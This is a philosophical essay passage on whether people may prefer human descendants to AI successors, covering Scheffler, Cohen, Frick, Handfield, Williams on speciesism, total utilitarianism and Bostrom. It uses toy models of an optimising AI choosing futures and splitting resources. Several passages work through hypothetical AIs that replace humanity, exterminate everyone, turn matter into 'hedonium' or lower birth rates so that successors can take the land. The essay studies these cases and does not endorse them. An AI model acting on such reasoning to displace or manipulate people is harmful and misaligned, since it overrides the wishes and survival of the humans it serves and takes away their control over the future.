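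Torres (2025) reports in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that Scheffler also thinks there is a "conservative dimension of valuing". People who value something usually want it to last, and if humanity disappeared, so would singing, dancing, friendship and jokes. This gives us a reason to want future people that doesn't depend on any relationship with them. But it doesn't give Ana a reason to want those people to be her descendants. A childless choirmaster has as much reason as she does to hope people will still be singing in 2300.

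On this account, how bad it would be for humanity to be replaced depends on whether the activities we value continue. If machines took over tomorrow, the loss would be enormous if they didn't value singing, but smaller if they sang and valued it as we do. Gradual change could also end singing, but more of what we value would probably survive because each generation could teach the next what it valued.

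Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, gives a more direct reason to resist replacement. He defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. Suppose Ana owns a bowl that her grandmother made. She might refuse to smash it to make room for a finer one because of its connection to her grandmother. A potter who admired the bowl might also refuse, because he values this particular bowl and not only the amount of beauty in it. Cohen recognises both ways of valuing a thing. If humanity is valuable in the way the potter thinks the bowl is, we have a reason to keep humanity even if Faggella is right that its successors would be better.

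*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that someone who always favours the best outcome can account for many of Cohen's examples by treating historical significance as valuable in itself. The old bowl would then have value that the new one lacks, so a bias would not be needed to explain why we should keep it. A successionist could accept this, count humanity's long history as part of its value, and still expect the machines to have greater value.

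Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the bias on psychology instead. People become attached to things in their lives, and severing those attachments hurts. On this account, the speed of change would matter a great deal. A sudden replacement would sever all of people's attachments at once, whereas over many generations people could become attached to each new arrangement as the old one faded. But this supports only a limited objection to extinction, since a gentle decline that nobody minded would sever no attachments painfully.

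Cohen's own view is less favourable to gradual change. Mogensen (2023) says in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that anyone who wants to conserve humanity in Cohen's sense will naturally care whether future people resemble us in mind and body. On this view, humanity would not have survived if our descendants became radically alien, however slowly they changed. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) consider in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* whether his conservatism yields a new objection to enhancement technologies. Such an objection might apply to Ana's enhanced grandchildren as well as to the machines.

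Mogensen also points out that Cohen treats valuable things that will exist in the future the same way as those that exist now. This gives opponents of successionism a reason to act early. If people build admirable artificial minds, the bias will apply to those minds too, and a later generation couldn't appeal to Cohen's view to justify replacing them with something better, including more human beings.

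Mogensen doubts that humanity is a suitable thing to conserve. Cohen applies his bias to things that are valuable on the whole, but not to unjust institutions with some good features. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended. Conservatives who value other species have a further complaint, since vertebrate extinction rates over the past 500 years have been at least as high as those behind earlier mass extinctions. These are good reasons not to treat humanity as flawless, but Ana could accept them and still want to conserve something narrower that only people keep going at present, such as a language, a musical tradition or the habit of looking after one's neighbours.

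In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) asks what moral reasons we have to ensure humanity's long-term survival. One answer is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and that the appropriate response is to sustain it. Mogensen explains that Frick defends the second answer by pointing to humanity's unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. This answer makes sense of why many people want humanity to continue indefinitely without wanting the largest population that the Earth can feed.

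On Frick's account, gradual change could be harmless if our descendants kept the capacities that make humanity valuable. Sudden replacement by machines with the same capacities would be worse, because we would lose one valuable thing and gain another, as when a museum burns one painting and buys a second. But this depends on what makes the machines a different thing from humanity. According to *‘Humanity’*, Frick ends by asking what the survival of humanity amounts to, without giving a positive answer.

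Some definitions remove the difference altogether. Torres notes that Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Under that definition, humanity might survive even if an AI killed every person on Earth, which would not reassure Ana. Mogensen suggests that people who care mainly about the values that govern the future could count strange descendants as human if we could endorse each transition because the values had changed for the right reasons. Slow change wouldn't be enough, since people can drift into something terrible over centuries, but it would give them chances to object.

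### Reasons to go on and reasons to stop

Handfield agrees that people have strong reasons to prolong the species, but he thinks the most important of them are partial, meaning that they depend on a generation's own attachments and projects. He starts from the fact that humanity cannot last for ever, because the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable and the universe will run out of usable energy. Extinction can therefore only be delayed, and some generation will have nobody to continue its projects.

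He represents the well-being of generation *i*, when there are *n* generations in all, as

w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n)

Here p_i stands for private goods, such as pleasure, which a generation produces and enjoys itself. The term s_i(n) stands for shared goods, which a generation gets from later ones, for example when they finish its cathedrals or uphold its laws. Either term can be negative. Handfield thinks our own lives may be worse if our descendants commit terrible injustices.

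Suppose, using invented figures, that our private goods are worth 6 and that one more generation would give us 3 in shared goods. Having children would then raise our total from 6 to 9. But if the planet is failing and our children's private goods would be worth −10, we would gain that 3 by creating lives so bad that it would be better if nobody lived them. We would have partial reasons to go on and impartial reasons to stop. Handfield thinks that humanity will almost certainly face this conflict if it survives long enough, because eventually *every* future generation's prospects will be bleak. Until then, he says, we can't rule out that later flourishing will make up for a few grim centuries.

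The reverse conflict is also possible. Later generations might live happily but destroy everything we cared about. Our partiality might then give us reason to prefer that they not exist, even though their existence would be impartially better. Handfield considers this less likely, since values seldom change so sharply from one generation to the next. But it is close to what opponents of successionism fear, because artificial minds might change faster than human cultures do.

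Handfield rejects the idea that a longer history is better in itself. He compares a population the size of New York's that lasts for a short time with one the size of Swindon's that lasts much longer. If the same number of people live in total, and live equally well, he sees no reason to prefer the Swindon history. He also doubts that human artefacts are worth preserving when nobody is left. If an asteroid were about to kill everyone, he wouldn't let one more person suffer a kick in the shins so that the contents of the Uffizi could outlast us. He thinks Cohen's conservative reasons could exist, but that the reasons to stop would one day outweigh them.

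Handfield's account makes cultural continuity more important than biology. If aliens who had never heard of us wrote the symphonies we hoped our grandchildren would write, we would gain no shared goods. Machines that learned from us and carried on our work might provide some. Handfield assumes that no other species will be culturally continuous with us, so he doesn't need to decide whether such machines would. On his reasoning, though, gradual change is acceptable as long as human traditions continue, and a sudden takeover is bad in proportion to how much of those traditions it ends.

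Handfield warns that the last generations may refuse to see that their time is up, since they will have so much to lose. A successionist could already say the same of people who oppose replacement. However, Handfield's impartial reason for ending the species is that future human lives would be wretched, and he doesn't argue that we should make way for somebody happier. At most, his warning gives Ana a reason to distrust her optimism if she starts arguing that her descendants will be fine on a dying planet.

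### The charge of speciesism

If Ana's attachment extends to all humanity, it still excludes everyone who isn't human. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, recount a complaint about this kind of preference in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly grew frustrated with Elon Musk's worries about machines destroying humanity and called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over future digital life. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the label fits them. They care about minds of any kind and expect a hastily built superintelligence to fill the universe with nothing of value to anyone. But they hope that humanity will one day build minds that surpass its own, so their objection, unlike Ana's, wouldn't apply to a successor that really was worthy.

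The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" to suggest a parallel with racism, and Peter Singer turned the parallel into an argument. In Jaquet's summary (*Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, 2025), racism is wrong because it violates the principle that we should give equal consideration to equal interests, and giving less weight to an animal's interests because it isn't human is wrong for the same reason. The principle doesn't require us to treat everyone alike, since a pig, for example, has no interest in voting. But if a pig would suffer as much as a child from the same injury, its suffering matters as much. The same would be true of a machine that could suffer.

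In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams defends giving special consideration to human beings. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains that Williams starts from the idea that humans matter more *to us*, and gives up any claim that they matter from the point of view of the universe. Singer's followers think this preference needs a justification, and that we should care instead about some property such as sentience or rationality. Williams asks why those properties are worth caring about. If his opponents answer that the properties matter to us, then so does being human. If they answer that the properties are simply better, he suspects them of imagining that their favourite properties are "being cheered on by the universe".

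Critics of speciesism can reply to Williams that they don't need the universe's point of view any more than he does. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")* observe that when humans judge that they *aren't* more important, they also do so from a human point of view. This seems right. Williams has shown that Singer has no firmer foundation than he has, but people who both start from a human point of view can still disagree about what follows from it. Someone who already thinks that pain is bad wherever it occurs has a reason to be uneasy about ignoring a pig's pain.

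Williams's own example closely resembles the dispute over successionism. Aliens who are wiser and better than we are arrive and conclude that removing us would improve the universe. Williams asked whether we should help them. He doubted that people who care only about properties like rationality could justify resisting. Everyone else can appeal to loyalty to their species, which he compared to loyalty to an ethnic or cultural group that a stronger one wants to dominate or absorb. He knew that such loyalties have often come with lies and violence, but he thought they could also give a life richness and character.

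His critics worry about the comparison with ethnic loyalty. Williams observed that racists usually offer false reasons for their behaviour, such as invented differences in intelligence, whereas people who favour humans tend to treat "it's a human being" as reason enough. Julian Savulescu replies that this difference is accidental, since a racist could treat "he's white" as reason enough. Grau answers that Williams was describing how people think and never claimed that they had to think that way. Grau reads Williams accurately, and Williams admitted that the difference didn't prove him innocent of prejudice. But Savulescu's racist still has a reason of the same form as Ana's, so we need to know why hers is better.

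Other defenders of favouring humans point to something that goes along with being human, such as the ability to reason. In *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, Jaquet argues that a feature can justify discriminating only on the basis of that same feature. If reason is what counts, we should favour those who can reason, not humans as such, even if all humans, and nothing else, could reason. This objection would apply to anyone who used Frick's list of capacities to argue for favouring humans over machines with the same capacities. Frick could reply that the capacities explain why humanity is worth sustaining, and that valuing a particular thing isn't the same as ranking everything by its qualities.

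Someone who argues from wanting descendants can't necessarily ignore all this just because she doesn't claim that humans have a higher moral status. Jaquet gives the example of Buck, who is white and treats white people better because he disrespects black people, but has never thought about anyone's moral status. Buck is obviously a racist. So if favouring humans is wrong in the way that racism is wrong, someone who favours humans can't excuse herself by saying that it is only a preference.

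### Is it more like family or more like race?

Favouring one's family seems acceptable partly because relatives share a history. A white man shares no such history with most white people, so on Scheffler's and Kolodny's view, his race gives him no similar reason to favour them. But no one shares such a history with most human beings either. If only personal relationships can justify partiality, then favouring the whole species looks more like favouring one's race than favouring one's family.

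It also matters what the favouritism does to those it leaves out. Parents may read bedtime stories only to their own children, but they may not steal the neighbours' food. Racism has typically involved enslaving people, excluding them or denying them protection, and much of what humans do to animals is closer to this than to withholding a favour. Declining to build humanity's successors is different, because Ana would not be depriving anyone who already exists. If artificial minds that could suffer did exist, and she wanted to enslave or destroy them so that humans could keep the Earth to themselves, her preference would look much more like racism.

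This doesn't clear her completely. Imagine a man who wants everyone alive in the year 3000 to be white. He wouldn't hurt anybody, only encourage white couples to have more children. Most of us would still find his wish repugnant, perhaps because it almost certainly expresses contempt for other people. But even if he insists that it doesn't and that he just likes the idea, there would still be something badly wrong with caring so much about skin colour, which has no bearing on whether future people could love one another or understand his letters.

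Ana differs from him if she wants more than the label, such as people who grow up slowly in somebody's care and find the same things funny. That wish needn't express contempt for minds that are different, and it isn't strictly about biology. Jaquet discusses the imaginary case of Anomaly, a baby who has human parents but DNA so altered that she isn't human on a genetic definition. He expects that even people who say humans matter more would insist that she *is* human and that the definition must be wrong.

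If he is right, people's loyalty depends on something other than DNA, perhaps on whether someone was born to human parents and taken into a human home. This would make it more like family loyalty than Singer's comparison suggests. Ana's reasons for favouring human beings could then extend to an artificial child whom people had raised as their own.

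## Whether a world made as good as possible would contain one's descendants

Even if morality permits Ana to favour her own line, the best possible world may not contain her descendants. The third step of the argument from wanting descendants was that I have no reason to think optimising the world for what is right would satisfy my wish for them. We can test this with two small models, one of choosing among many futures and one of sharing resources between people and their successors.

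### Choosing the best of a thousand futures

Suppose an AI can bring about any one of 1,000 possible futures, and it picks the best. Each future has a score G for how good it is and a score S for how well it satisfies Ana's wish for descendants. Both scores follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a score of 1 is higher than about 84 per cent of the others. The correlation r measures how closely the two scores go together:

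S = rG + √(1 − r²) × N

Here N is another standard normal variable, independent of G. On average, the best of 1,000 futures scores about 3.24 on G. Since N averages zero, that future's average score on S is about 3.24r.

| Correlation r | Average S of the best future | Share of all futures with a higher S than that |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | −1.62 | 95% |

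With a correlation of 0.5, Ana can expect to do better than she would in about 95 per cent of the futures. She still gets only half the score she could have had, because the future that suits her best also scores about 3.24 on S. If the AI could choose among a million futures, the best would score about 4.86 on G and 2.43 on S, so Ana would be better off than before but further below the score of the future she would have chosen.

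With a correlation of zero, the best future suits her no better and no worse than one drawn at random. It may still contain her descendants. If 900 of the 1,000 futures contain them, and a future's goodness is unrelated to whether it contains them, there is a 90 per cent chance that the best future does.

The second step of the argument was only about evidence, so it doesn't show that the correlation is zero. Ana's wish to be home by six is no evidence about how well the railway runs, but she gets home by six more often when it runs well. A nuclear war would be terrible for everyone and would probably end her line, wherever her wish for descendants came from. The correlation is surely positive across the futures that people usually worry about.

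The correlation may not stay positive among the very best futures. Suppose 500 of the futures are disasters that also end Ana's line, and among the other 500, goodness is unrelated to her wish. The overall correlation would be strong, but picking the best future would serve her wish no better than picking a future at random from those without a disaster. Assuming bell curves rules out this case, because the relationship between G and S is then the same at the top of the range as in the middle.

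Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a reason to expect the relationship to weaken. People with very different values now agree on the value of health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology lets people pursue their final aims more directly, they will agree less. For example, a life designed for the most pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences. Anyone who thinks that well-being consists in getting what one wants would consider that a poor life, and it would also be poorly suited to raising grandchildren.

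A commenter on *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* accepts that correlations tend to break down at extremes, but gives some reasons for optimism about moral agreement. Human brains are very similar, and people's moral views have converged a good deal even though modern life is already extreme by the standards of our evolutionary past. The universe is also very large, while most people's non-moral preferences are about how their own lives go. This last reason helps Ana most, because her descendants could live on one planet while nearly everything else was used for some other purpose. Whether the best future would leave them that planet depends on how value adds up.

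### Sharing resources with a successor

Suppose the AI divides a fixed stock of resources between human descendants, who produce 1 unit of value for each unit of resources, and artificial successors, who produce 1.01. Let x be the descendants' share. If value simply adds up, the total is

x + 1.01(1 − x) = 1.01 − 0.01x

which is largest when x is zero. The descendants get nothing, even though giving them everything would have cost less than 1 per cent of the possible value.

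Now suppose that each side's value grows with the square root of its share, so that the first resources given to either side matter more than later ones. The total is

√x + 1.01√(1 − x)

The best division is the one where a little more for either side would add the same amount of value, which gives x = 1/(1 + 1.01²), or about 49.5 per cent. If we replace 1.01 with 10, the descendants still get 1/(1 + 10²), or about 1 per cent. That may be plenty. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an earlier essay in the same series, estimates that civilisation could eventually affect 20 billion galaxies, and 1 per cent of those is 200 million.

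With the square root, the descendants always get something, because the curve is infinitely steep at zero and the first bit of resources given to them always adds more value than the last bit given to anyone else. A curve with a finite slope at zero doesn't guarantee this. If we use the logarithm of one plus each side's share, the descendants get about 49 per cent when the multiplier is 1.01, but nothing once it reaches 2.

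The descendants get a share only because the square root applies to each side separately. If we add up all the value first and then take the square root of the total, they get nothing again, because whatever maximizes the total also maximizes its square root. So Ana's line needs diminishing returns to *each kind of being*, not just to value in general. That assumption makes sense only if variety is good or if humans contribute something that more machines couldn't replace.

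I chose the multipliers of 1.01 and 10 for illustration, and the true figure could be far from either. Mogensen mentions that digital minds might contribute enormous value or disvalue, because people could copy them easily and because they could have kinds of experience that biological minds can't. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses of resources to be far better than almost all others, much as a few books outsell almost all others. If value is proportional to resources, the best future would then devote nearly all of them to the most efficient use. It would be a remarkable coincidence if that use were supporting families like Ana's.

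A further assumption is that no unit of resources can serve both sides. Forethought gives the example of people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom, who might agree to create beings with plenty of both. Similarly, if Ana's descendants could gradually become as happy as any machine and she still regarded them as hers, the resources would not need to be divided. But when two aims each require resources in a very particular form, Forethought thinks a combined use is unlikely to serve either well.

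The model also treats resources as if nobody had them yet, but people are already using some of them to stay alive. Theories of ethics disagree about how much that matters.

### Replacing people with happier ones

According to total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Suppose 8 billion people each have 50 units of well-being, and an AI could replace them with 8 billion artificial minds that each have 51. The replacement would increase the total by 8 billion units. If the right act is the one with the best outcome, it would be right to kill everyone painlessly to achieve this, provided no alternative was better. Philosophers call this the replacement objection to the theory.

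Utilitarians usually explain the wrongness of killing by what the victim loses and by the grief and fear of those who remain. Neither explanation works here, because the newcomers' well-being more than makes up for what the victims would have had, and nobody remains to grieve. Utilitarians can also say that people should follow a strict rule against killing because they often misjudge the consequences. This is good advice for people, but the third step concerns a world that someone has optimised correctly. A utilitarian therefore has to accept the replacement or change the theory.

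Total utilitarianism doesn't always favour machines. If artificial minds felt nothing, their well-being would be zero and people should get all the resources. But in either case, being human has no value in itself. Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale for measuring the future is similar. Its zero point is extinction, which they define as the human population falling to zero *without a morally valuable successor*. A future in which worthy machines had replaced everyone would not be extinction in this sense, and could be close to the best. The scale also allows someone to rank such a future low, if they hold what Moorhouse calls a "humanity forever" view in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*.

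On some theories of value, the best world would contain neither people nor successors. Mogensen quotes the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life at all. Total utilitarianism could lead to the same result if every sentient being suffered more than it enjoyed. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, imagines an AI that discovers this is the case. The highest achievable total welfare would then be zero, and the AI would exterminate everyone to reach it. Most people say they are happy, but he wonders whether evolution has deluded us about this. If so, even Ana's confidence that her grandchildren would enjoy their lives might be weak evidence that they would.

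### The living and the merely possible

On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Many philosophers drawn to such views also accept the procreation asymmetry, the claim that we have a reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable, but no reason to create someone just because her life would be happy.

One of Panickssery's readers used the asymmetry against successionism. Artificial minds that don't exist have no preferences, so we frustrate nobody by never creating them. Living people do have preferences, and the reader believes that most of them want humanity to continue. A utilitarian who counts only the preferences of those who exist should therefore oppose replacement. Counting this way would also change the answer in the division model, because the successors' 1.01 wouldn't count until they existed.

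Another reader thought this was only half of the matter. Merely possible beings will never resent our failure to create them, but if we did create them, they might be very glad. The first reader answered with an argument drawing on Richard Jeffrey's work in decision theory. On this account, to want something is to prefer being certain of it to one's present state. Someone who exists can wish she had never been born, but she can't wish that she *had* been born, because she is already certain of that. So creating a person can frustrate a preference but can't satisfy one.

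This argument works only if every preference is a wish for change. Someone drinking tea can prefer it to coffee while knowing that she is drinking tea, and a happy person can prefer having been born to not having been. A third participant added that we can often work out what a possible person would prefer, just as an engineer can allow for the weight of people who haven't been born yet. The first reader replied that we don't count hypothetical votes in an election. The analogy is fair if morality is a way of settling disputes among those who exist, but someone who thinks happiness is good wherever it occurs has no reason to accept it.

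Even if the asymmetry is true, it supports Ana's position less than it seems to. Her great-grandchildren don't exist either, so we have no more reason to create them for their own sake than to create the machines. We have a reason to create them only because living people want them. If people stopped wanting descendants, the best outcome on this view might be for everyone alive to have a long and happy life and for nobody to follow them. Once someone has built artificial minds with preferences of their own, those preferences count too.

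The other half of the asymmetry could even provide an objection to Ana's having descendants. If miserable lives count against creating people and happy lives never count in favour, then a future with billions of happy people and a few miserable ones seems worse than an empty one. Mogensen denies that the asymmetry supports this conclusion. One way to avoid it is to let happy lives cancel out miserable ones without giving us a reason to create anyone. That would remove the objection, but it still wouldn't make a world with Ana's descendants better than one without them.

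### Several goods and several kinds of mind

Pluralists think things besides happiness are good in themselves, such as knowledge, friendship and beauty. The best world might still not include humans, because machines might be better at friendship too. Humans are sure to be included only if one of the goods on the list is something machines can't supply.

Variety might be such a good. In the division model with square roots, the descendants get their 49.5 per cent because of variety. But that figure assumes only two kinds of being. If there could be a thousand kinds of mind, all equally valuable, the best division would give each kind a thousandth, so human beings would survive, but with only that share.

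The continuation of humanity might itself be good, as Frick and Cohen suggest in different ways. How much this protects humanity depends on how it combines with other goods. If it is one item in a sum, enough bliss elsewhere can outweigh it. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the possibility that the value of the future is instead the *product* of several factors. In their illustration, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1, so five factors average 0.5 each, but their product averages only about 0.03. A single factor close to zero brings the whole product close to zero. So if the continuation of humanity were one of the factors, a future without people would be nearly worthless, however happy its machines were. I can't see how to show that it is one of the factors without first assuming that humanity's survival matters a great deal.

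Even a world that reserved half its resources for humans might not contain *Ana's* descendants. Her line could die out by chance within a few generations, as many do. If it survives in a large population whose members marry freely, it will tend to spread until nearly everyone is descended from her. So for the distant future, her wish for a continuing line is harder to tell apart from the wish for the species to continue than it is today.

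### What rights would protect

Many people would say that total utilitarianism goes wrong by ignoring rights. If existing people have a right not to be killed or sterilised, an AI that did only what was right couldn't replace them by either means, however much better their replacements would be. It would have to look for the best future it could reach without violating anyone's rights.

Such rights protect Ana's life and her ability to have children. Her children will have the same rights when they grow up, and so will theirs. But the rights don't require anyone to have children. Suppose the AI makes life so absorbing that couples have an average of 1.5 children. Each generation would be three quarters the size of the one before. A population of 8 billion would fall to about 450 million after ten generations and, at the same rate, to less than one person after eighty. Nobody would have killed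 or sterilised anybody, and the AI could by then have given the empty land to successors.

If the AI made parenthood unattractive in order to be rid of these people, perhaps this manipulation violated their rights. But it may only have offered them things they were glad to have. A right to have children if one wants them is different from a right to have one's grandchildren want them too, which few people would claim.

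### Starting from a world with people in it

Another of Panickssery's readers thinks the whole worry rests on a misunderstanding of optimisation. On this reader's view, optimising the world means improving it from its actual starting point, which includes humanity, rather than wiping it clean and filling it with whatever is best. Someone designing a universe from nothing might not include human beings, with their quarrels and mistakes, but the reader thinks that their already being here is reason enough for them to be part of what comes next. The reader also expects that doing the right thing will include letting people pursue their own preferences.

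This is a plausible account of what it means to improve something people already live in. A good town planner, for example, works from the existing town rather than asking which buildings she would put on an empty field.

However, the starting point makes a lasting difference only if the right theory of ethics gives weight to it. A total utilitarian AI would also start from the actual world, but it would treat the people in it as just part of what it had to work with. It could still be kind to them. Suppose successors would be 1 per cent better than people, and that either could last for a billion years. Replacing people would then gain as much value as ten million years of human life. Waiting until everyone now alive had died of old age might take 120 years, and would lose 1 per cent of that period's value, or a little over one year's worth. The AI could therefore give every living person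 a long and contented life, discourage them from having children, and still gain nearly all the value of replacing them.

So even where the reply succeeds, it mainly supports protecting people who are already alive. It would extend to their descendants if the good included people's long-term projects as well as their lives, because having descendants is one of the most common. An AI that cared about such projects might do little. One of Panickssery's readers imagined that it would end death, send probes to distant galaxies before they moved out of reach, and then leave people alone, because they enjoy working things out for themselves. In that world, Ana's children could give her as many grandchildren as they wanted.

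### Doing what is right and doing what is permitted

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasts two instructions that people might give to an AI far cleverer than they are. They could tell it to do what is morally right and trust it to find out what that is. Or they could tell it to do what humanity wants, so long as this is morally permissible. The AI would work out what humanity wants from people's idealised wishes, as in coherent extrapolated volition.

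Haggstrom quotes Bostrom's example of how the first instruction might turn out. Suppose an action is right only if no alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Running human brains isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die. The AI would be doing what is right, and Ana's descendants would get nothing, as in the division model when value simply adds up.

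The second instruction looks safer for her. If morality permits many futures, and most people want humanity to continue, the AI would choose one in which it does. The earlier difficulty, that Ana has a daughter and the AI doesn't, may also matter less. A solicitor may do things for a client's family that she would otherwise have no reason to do, and an AI acting for humanity might similarly act on the permission people have to favour their own.

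But the second instruction, to respect permissibility, protects Ana only under moral theories that leave people room to pursue their own concerns. Under the theory in Bostrom's example, which she has most reason to fear, the same test determines which actions are right and which are permissible, so only one action is permissible unless there is an exact tie. An AI given either instruction would then make hedonium.

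Bostrom would be inclined to accept a compromise in which everything becomes hedonium except the Milky Way, where people and animals could flourish for billions of years. He admits that anyone who prefers this doesn't put morality first in every case, but he thinks the preference is "consistent with placing great weight on morality". Haggstrom disagrees. He imagines Bostrom having to decide between hedonium everywhere and hedonium everywhere except the Milky Way. The other galaxies are the same either way, so the decision affects only the Milky Way. Haggstrom argues that Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ flourishing beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, which would be worse than every other immoral act in history combined. He suggests that defending this choice by pointing to the hedonium elsewhere may be like excusing a murder because 7 billion other people are still alive.

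If value is proportional to pleasure, as in Bostrom's example, Haggstrom is right that the size of the loss doesn't depend on what happens in other galaxies. Bostrom's remark that hedonium elsewhere would be nearly as great a good "in fractional terms" would make more sense if extra pleasure mattered less as the total grew. If value grew as the square root of total pleasure, for instance, the last of a hundred billion galaxies would add less than two millionths of what the first one added. Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the Milky Way, and objects only to describing it as compatible with taking morality very seriously.

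### Would people agree on the best world?

The third step would matter less if people could expect to like the best world once they understood it. An essay from Forethought considers whether most people with power would eventually agree on an accurate view of what makes the future good, and want to bring such a future about. It concludes that they probably wouldn't, whether or not moral realism is true.

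If moral realism is true, people may be more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs, because there would be moral facts to discover. But Forethought expects most people to find the truth strange and even alien, so they might learn it and fail to act on it. If moral beliefs do motivate people by their nature, people might prefer not to learn the truth. If realism is false and what is good depends on each person's idealised preferences, Ana's wishes are closer to what is good relative to her, but there is less reason to expect other people's idealised preferences to match hers. Forethought points out that even two classical utilitarians would need to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences were best, and on what sort of brain or machine produced them most efficiently.

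Present moral agreement is weak evidence that people's views would not diverge later. Two people who set off from the same place and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but they may not be after a hundred miles. People also have reasons to conform that might disappear. For example, in 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church said he had received a revelation that the church should give up polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

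This analysis gives Ana some reason, whether or not realism is true, to expect that a world somebody else has made as good as possible would differ from the one she wants. But it also gives her reason to think it less likely that anyone will bring about the best world. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. Forethought is more hopeful that people with different values will divide the universe by agreement than that they will all come to want the same thing.

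Superintelligent advisers might not lead people to choose what is best either. Forethought imagines a woman choosing a birthday present for her partner. She suspects that after countless years of ethical reflection, she could no longer justify caring more about him than about anyone else. She could spend the money as her wiser self would recommend, but she may well buy the present.

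## What to do when one's preference and the good conflict

Suppose Ana is convinced that the best possible future contains none of her descendants, but she wants descendants anyway. If morality permits people to put their own families first, she may be able to act on her wish without doing anything wrong. But suppose there will be a vote on whether to hand the planet over to artificial successors after the last human generation has lived out its life in comfort, and Ana believes morality requires her to vote yes. Philosophers disagree about whether this settles how she should vote.

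### Must she do her duty?

Many people would say that when a preference conflicts with the good, we should do what is good, because moral requirements override everything else. On this view, Ana may grieve for the grandchildren she won't have, but she must vote yes, just as a witness who loves her brother must still tell the court what she saw him do. This seems right about most ordinary wrongs, since nobody thinks a man may steal a car because he wants it very much.

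It is harder to explain why moral requirements should always take priority. If "morally required" means "supported by the strongest reasons of every kind", they take priority by definition, but then Ana can't know what morality requires until she has weighed her wish for descendants along with everything else. If morality is only one source of reasons, someone has to show that it outweighs the others even when the world would gain little and she would lose most of what she lives for.

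Sidgwick doubted that anyone could show this. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he concluded that aiming at everyone's good and aiming at one's own are equally reasonable, and that reason can't decide between them when they conflict, a view known as the dualism of practical reason. Sidgwick was thinking of a person's own happiness, so his version covers Ana's line only if having it would make her happier. But we could widen the dualism to set everything she is partial to against the good of all, and then she could reasonably vote either way.

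This view gives Ana no guidance just when she needs it. The result dismayed Sidgwick himself, who wrote that it reduced the cosmos of duty to a chaos. The view also seems too permissive, since it implies that a man who could save a city by giving up his own happiness could just as reasonably let the city burn. Parfit later proposed a more moderate view, on which we can compare the two kinds of reason, but only roughly. Ana might then have sufficient reason to vote either way if the successors would be slightly better off than people, but not if they would be vastly better off.

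Philippa Foot questioned whether moral demands give everyone reasons to comply. Kant had distinguished hypothetical imperatives, such as "take the early train if you want to be in London by noon", from categorical ones, which apply regardless of what you want. Moral demands seem categorical, since a thief can't escape them by saying he doesn't care about honesty. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Foot pointed out that the same is true of etiquette. Someone who receives an invitation written in the third person should reply in the third person, even if he finds etiquette silly. Yet few of us think this rule by itself gives him a reason to do so. So the fact that moral demands apply to people who don't care about them doesn't show that those people have reason to comply.

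On Foot's view, if Ana cares nothing for the good of all, she can vote no without being irrational, though we may still call her selfish. If she cares about it, as most people do to some extent, she has reasons on both sides. Foot didn't think this weakened morality. She compared moral people to volunteers in a fight for liberty and justice, and noted that the people of Leningrad held out through a terrible siege even though their devotion to the city was contingent.

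Constructivists also face the main objection. Foot can call a torturer like Caligula wicked, but if he cares nothing for his victims, she can't accuse him of ignoring a reason to stop. She eventually gave up the view.

Williams extended the thought from moral reasons to all reasons. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from what already motivates her. As Samuel reconstructs his argument, a reason to do something must be able to explain why someone does it. A consideration that could never connect with anything a person cares about could never explain what she does, so it isn't a reason for her.

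In a Henry James story that Williams used as an example, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything to do with military life. Williams thought the family's claim is false if nothing Owen cares about would lead him to enlist. In the same way, Ana may vote no if nothing she cares about could lead her, by sound deliberation, to vote yes. But on this theory, her great-grandchildren also have no obligation to carry on the line for her sake.

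Williams faces the same objection, since on his account a brutal husband has no reason to treat his wife better if nothing he cares about gives him one. Samuel reports that T. M. Scanlon answers the demand for a link between reasons and motivation by saying that a consideration's grip on someone just is its being a reason for her. Christine Korsgaard finds this kind of answer unsatisfying because, if it is simply one more fact about the world that Ana has a reason to vote yes, she could recognise the fact and remain indifferent. An externalist realist, in Carlsmith's terms, would accept that this could happen and say that she should vote yes all the same.

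### Wanting to do what is right, whatever it is

Some people would feel no conflict in Ana's position. A hypothetical person, Clara, wants only to do what is right, whatever that is. She campaigned for humanity's survival while she believed it was best. When she becomes convinced that replacement is best, she changes sides without reluctance.

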